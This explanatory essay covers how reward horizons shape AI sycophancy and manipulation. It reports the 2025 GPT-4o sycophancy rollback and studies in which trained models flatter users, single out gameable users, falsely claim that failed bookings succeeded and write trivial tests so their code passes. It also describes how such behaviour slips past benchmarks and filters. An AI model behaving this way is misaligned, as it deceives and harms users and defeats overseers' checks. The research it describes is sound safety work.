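This kind of problem reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

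OpenAI says it trains the model by giving it a prompt and scoring its responses with reward signals from several sources, which is a one-turn objective. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings can favor agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

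OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. But the A/B tests measured ratings and patterns of use, so they had the same flaw as the reward, because users who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up in a test as they do in training.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help if users come to regret being flattered, as they do clicking on clickbait. But it also lengthens the horizon, so a response that makes someone dependent on the assistant could earn credit for her later satisfaction.

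### Models that learn which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when user ratings are the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. A simulated user rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process.

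| Situation | Model's turns per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to indulge a harmful habit | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | 2 | Pretend that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user asks whether to try something risky | 2 | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |

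The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Half of the situations had only one turn, so a bandit objective was enough to produce it.

In the first version, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It used the personal background in the prompt to tell the two groups apart, and the result held even when that background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

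This is what a contextual bandit is supposed to do. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 7 and harmful encouragement 2, while gameable users rate them 3 and 9.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 6.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 7.04 |

The targeted policy does best for the same reason that showing article A to sports readers and article B to politics readers does best. Its average rating is only 0.12 points higher than that of honest advice, so a developer who watched that average would see a small improvement and no sign of harm.

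Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the behavior, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led to a subtler tactic. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all.

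The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how common this would be among real people. The models were also small by 2026 standards. Larger models might start out safer, but they would also be better at working out which users to target.

Only the two-turn situations could reward planning. Simulated users who took the risky action usually had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. A conversation's score was the average over its turns, so the model's first response got credit for the later rating. This created an incentive for manipulative planning, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that risky choices don't usually turn out so well.

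### Keeping the one-step objective on purpose

MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues tested, applies the bandit's short horizon to multi-step tasks by scoring each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The model can still learn actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can tell in advance that they are worthwhile.

The purpose is to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to earn the high reward. Besides the loan and camera experiments described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues used a programming task in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough.

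Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.8 for writing either simple or thorough tests. It then earns 1.0 if it wrote simple tests, because its code passes all of them, but 0.6 if it wrote thorough tests, because its code passes only 60% of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.8 for simple tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so it favors simple tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.8 either way, so it doesn't favor simple tests.

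In ten training runs of each method, the ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA learner earned less reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from the horizon. In the loan task, MONA reached about the best score possible without using the applicant's nationality.

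The method's main drawback is that it also rules out good strategies if the overseer can't recognize them as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so a learner that depended on their approval would probably never have made it. Noisy approval also causes problems. In the camera task, learners with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to do the job, but the cheating returned when the horizon was too long.

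MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, and their incentive analysis shows that a MONA learner still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o update or the one-turn results of Williams and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which for a chat assistant might mean less than a full response.

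In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead. They intended MONA for models whose plans people can no longer follow.

### Training on whole conversations and tasks

Much research has since moved away from the single response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than five hundred works and contrasts preference training, which has a horizon of 1, with agentic training. In agentic training, the model takes many actions, such as searching the web or running code, and sees the results of each before choosing the next. This training maximizes the discounted sum of rewards over all the steps. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating a one-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task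 as an MDP.

In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for example, the model receives a single reward between 0 and 1 after its last turn. This resembles the reward at the end of a single response, but the environment reacts to the model's actions between turns. An early action can therefore change the situation the model faces later, so the proof that a bandit has nothing to plan for no longer applies.

In many agentic tasks, the model changes files and web pages. A model trained to fix software learns to plan, but its reward gives it no reason to plan around a person's opinions. Manipulation is a greater concern when the environment includes a user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains assistants on complete conversations with a simulated user, whose next message depends on what the assistant just wrote. Training compares a group of conversations on the same task and favors the responses in those that earned more reward.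 An early response can therefore earn credit for making the simulated user easier to satisfy.

Keeping the standard of judgment fixed doesn't fully solve this. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from the ratings of a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot to maximize that reward over many turns. The chatbot gains nothing by giving Charlie new preferences. But if he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought when he gave his ratings, it can earn more reward by encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

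There is still little evidence that training over more steps makes models manipulate users more. In the programming task, a language model trained over two steps learned to use the first to make the second easier, but it did so by weakening the test, not a person's judgment. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps with their simulated users and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve, so the result is weak evidence about what better optimizers would do.

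Longer interactions can make a model more sycophantic even without new training. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models in a multi-turn setup that included feedback and chances to reconsider. Sycophancy was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a single turn, and accuracy was 6.3 points lower. A developer who finds sycophancy in a model trained on long conversations therefore can't assume the training objective caused it. To find out, they would have to train the same model with a one-turn objective and test both versions in conversations of the same length.

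The choice of reward matters even more when the reward covers a whole conversation. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Kuaishou, built a simulated user for marketing conversations and found that better responses did not necessarily lead to more sales. A company that trained an assistant to maximize sales over such conversations would reward whatever persuades customers, whether or not it improves the answers they get.
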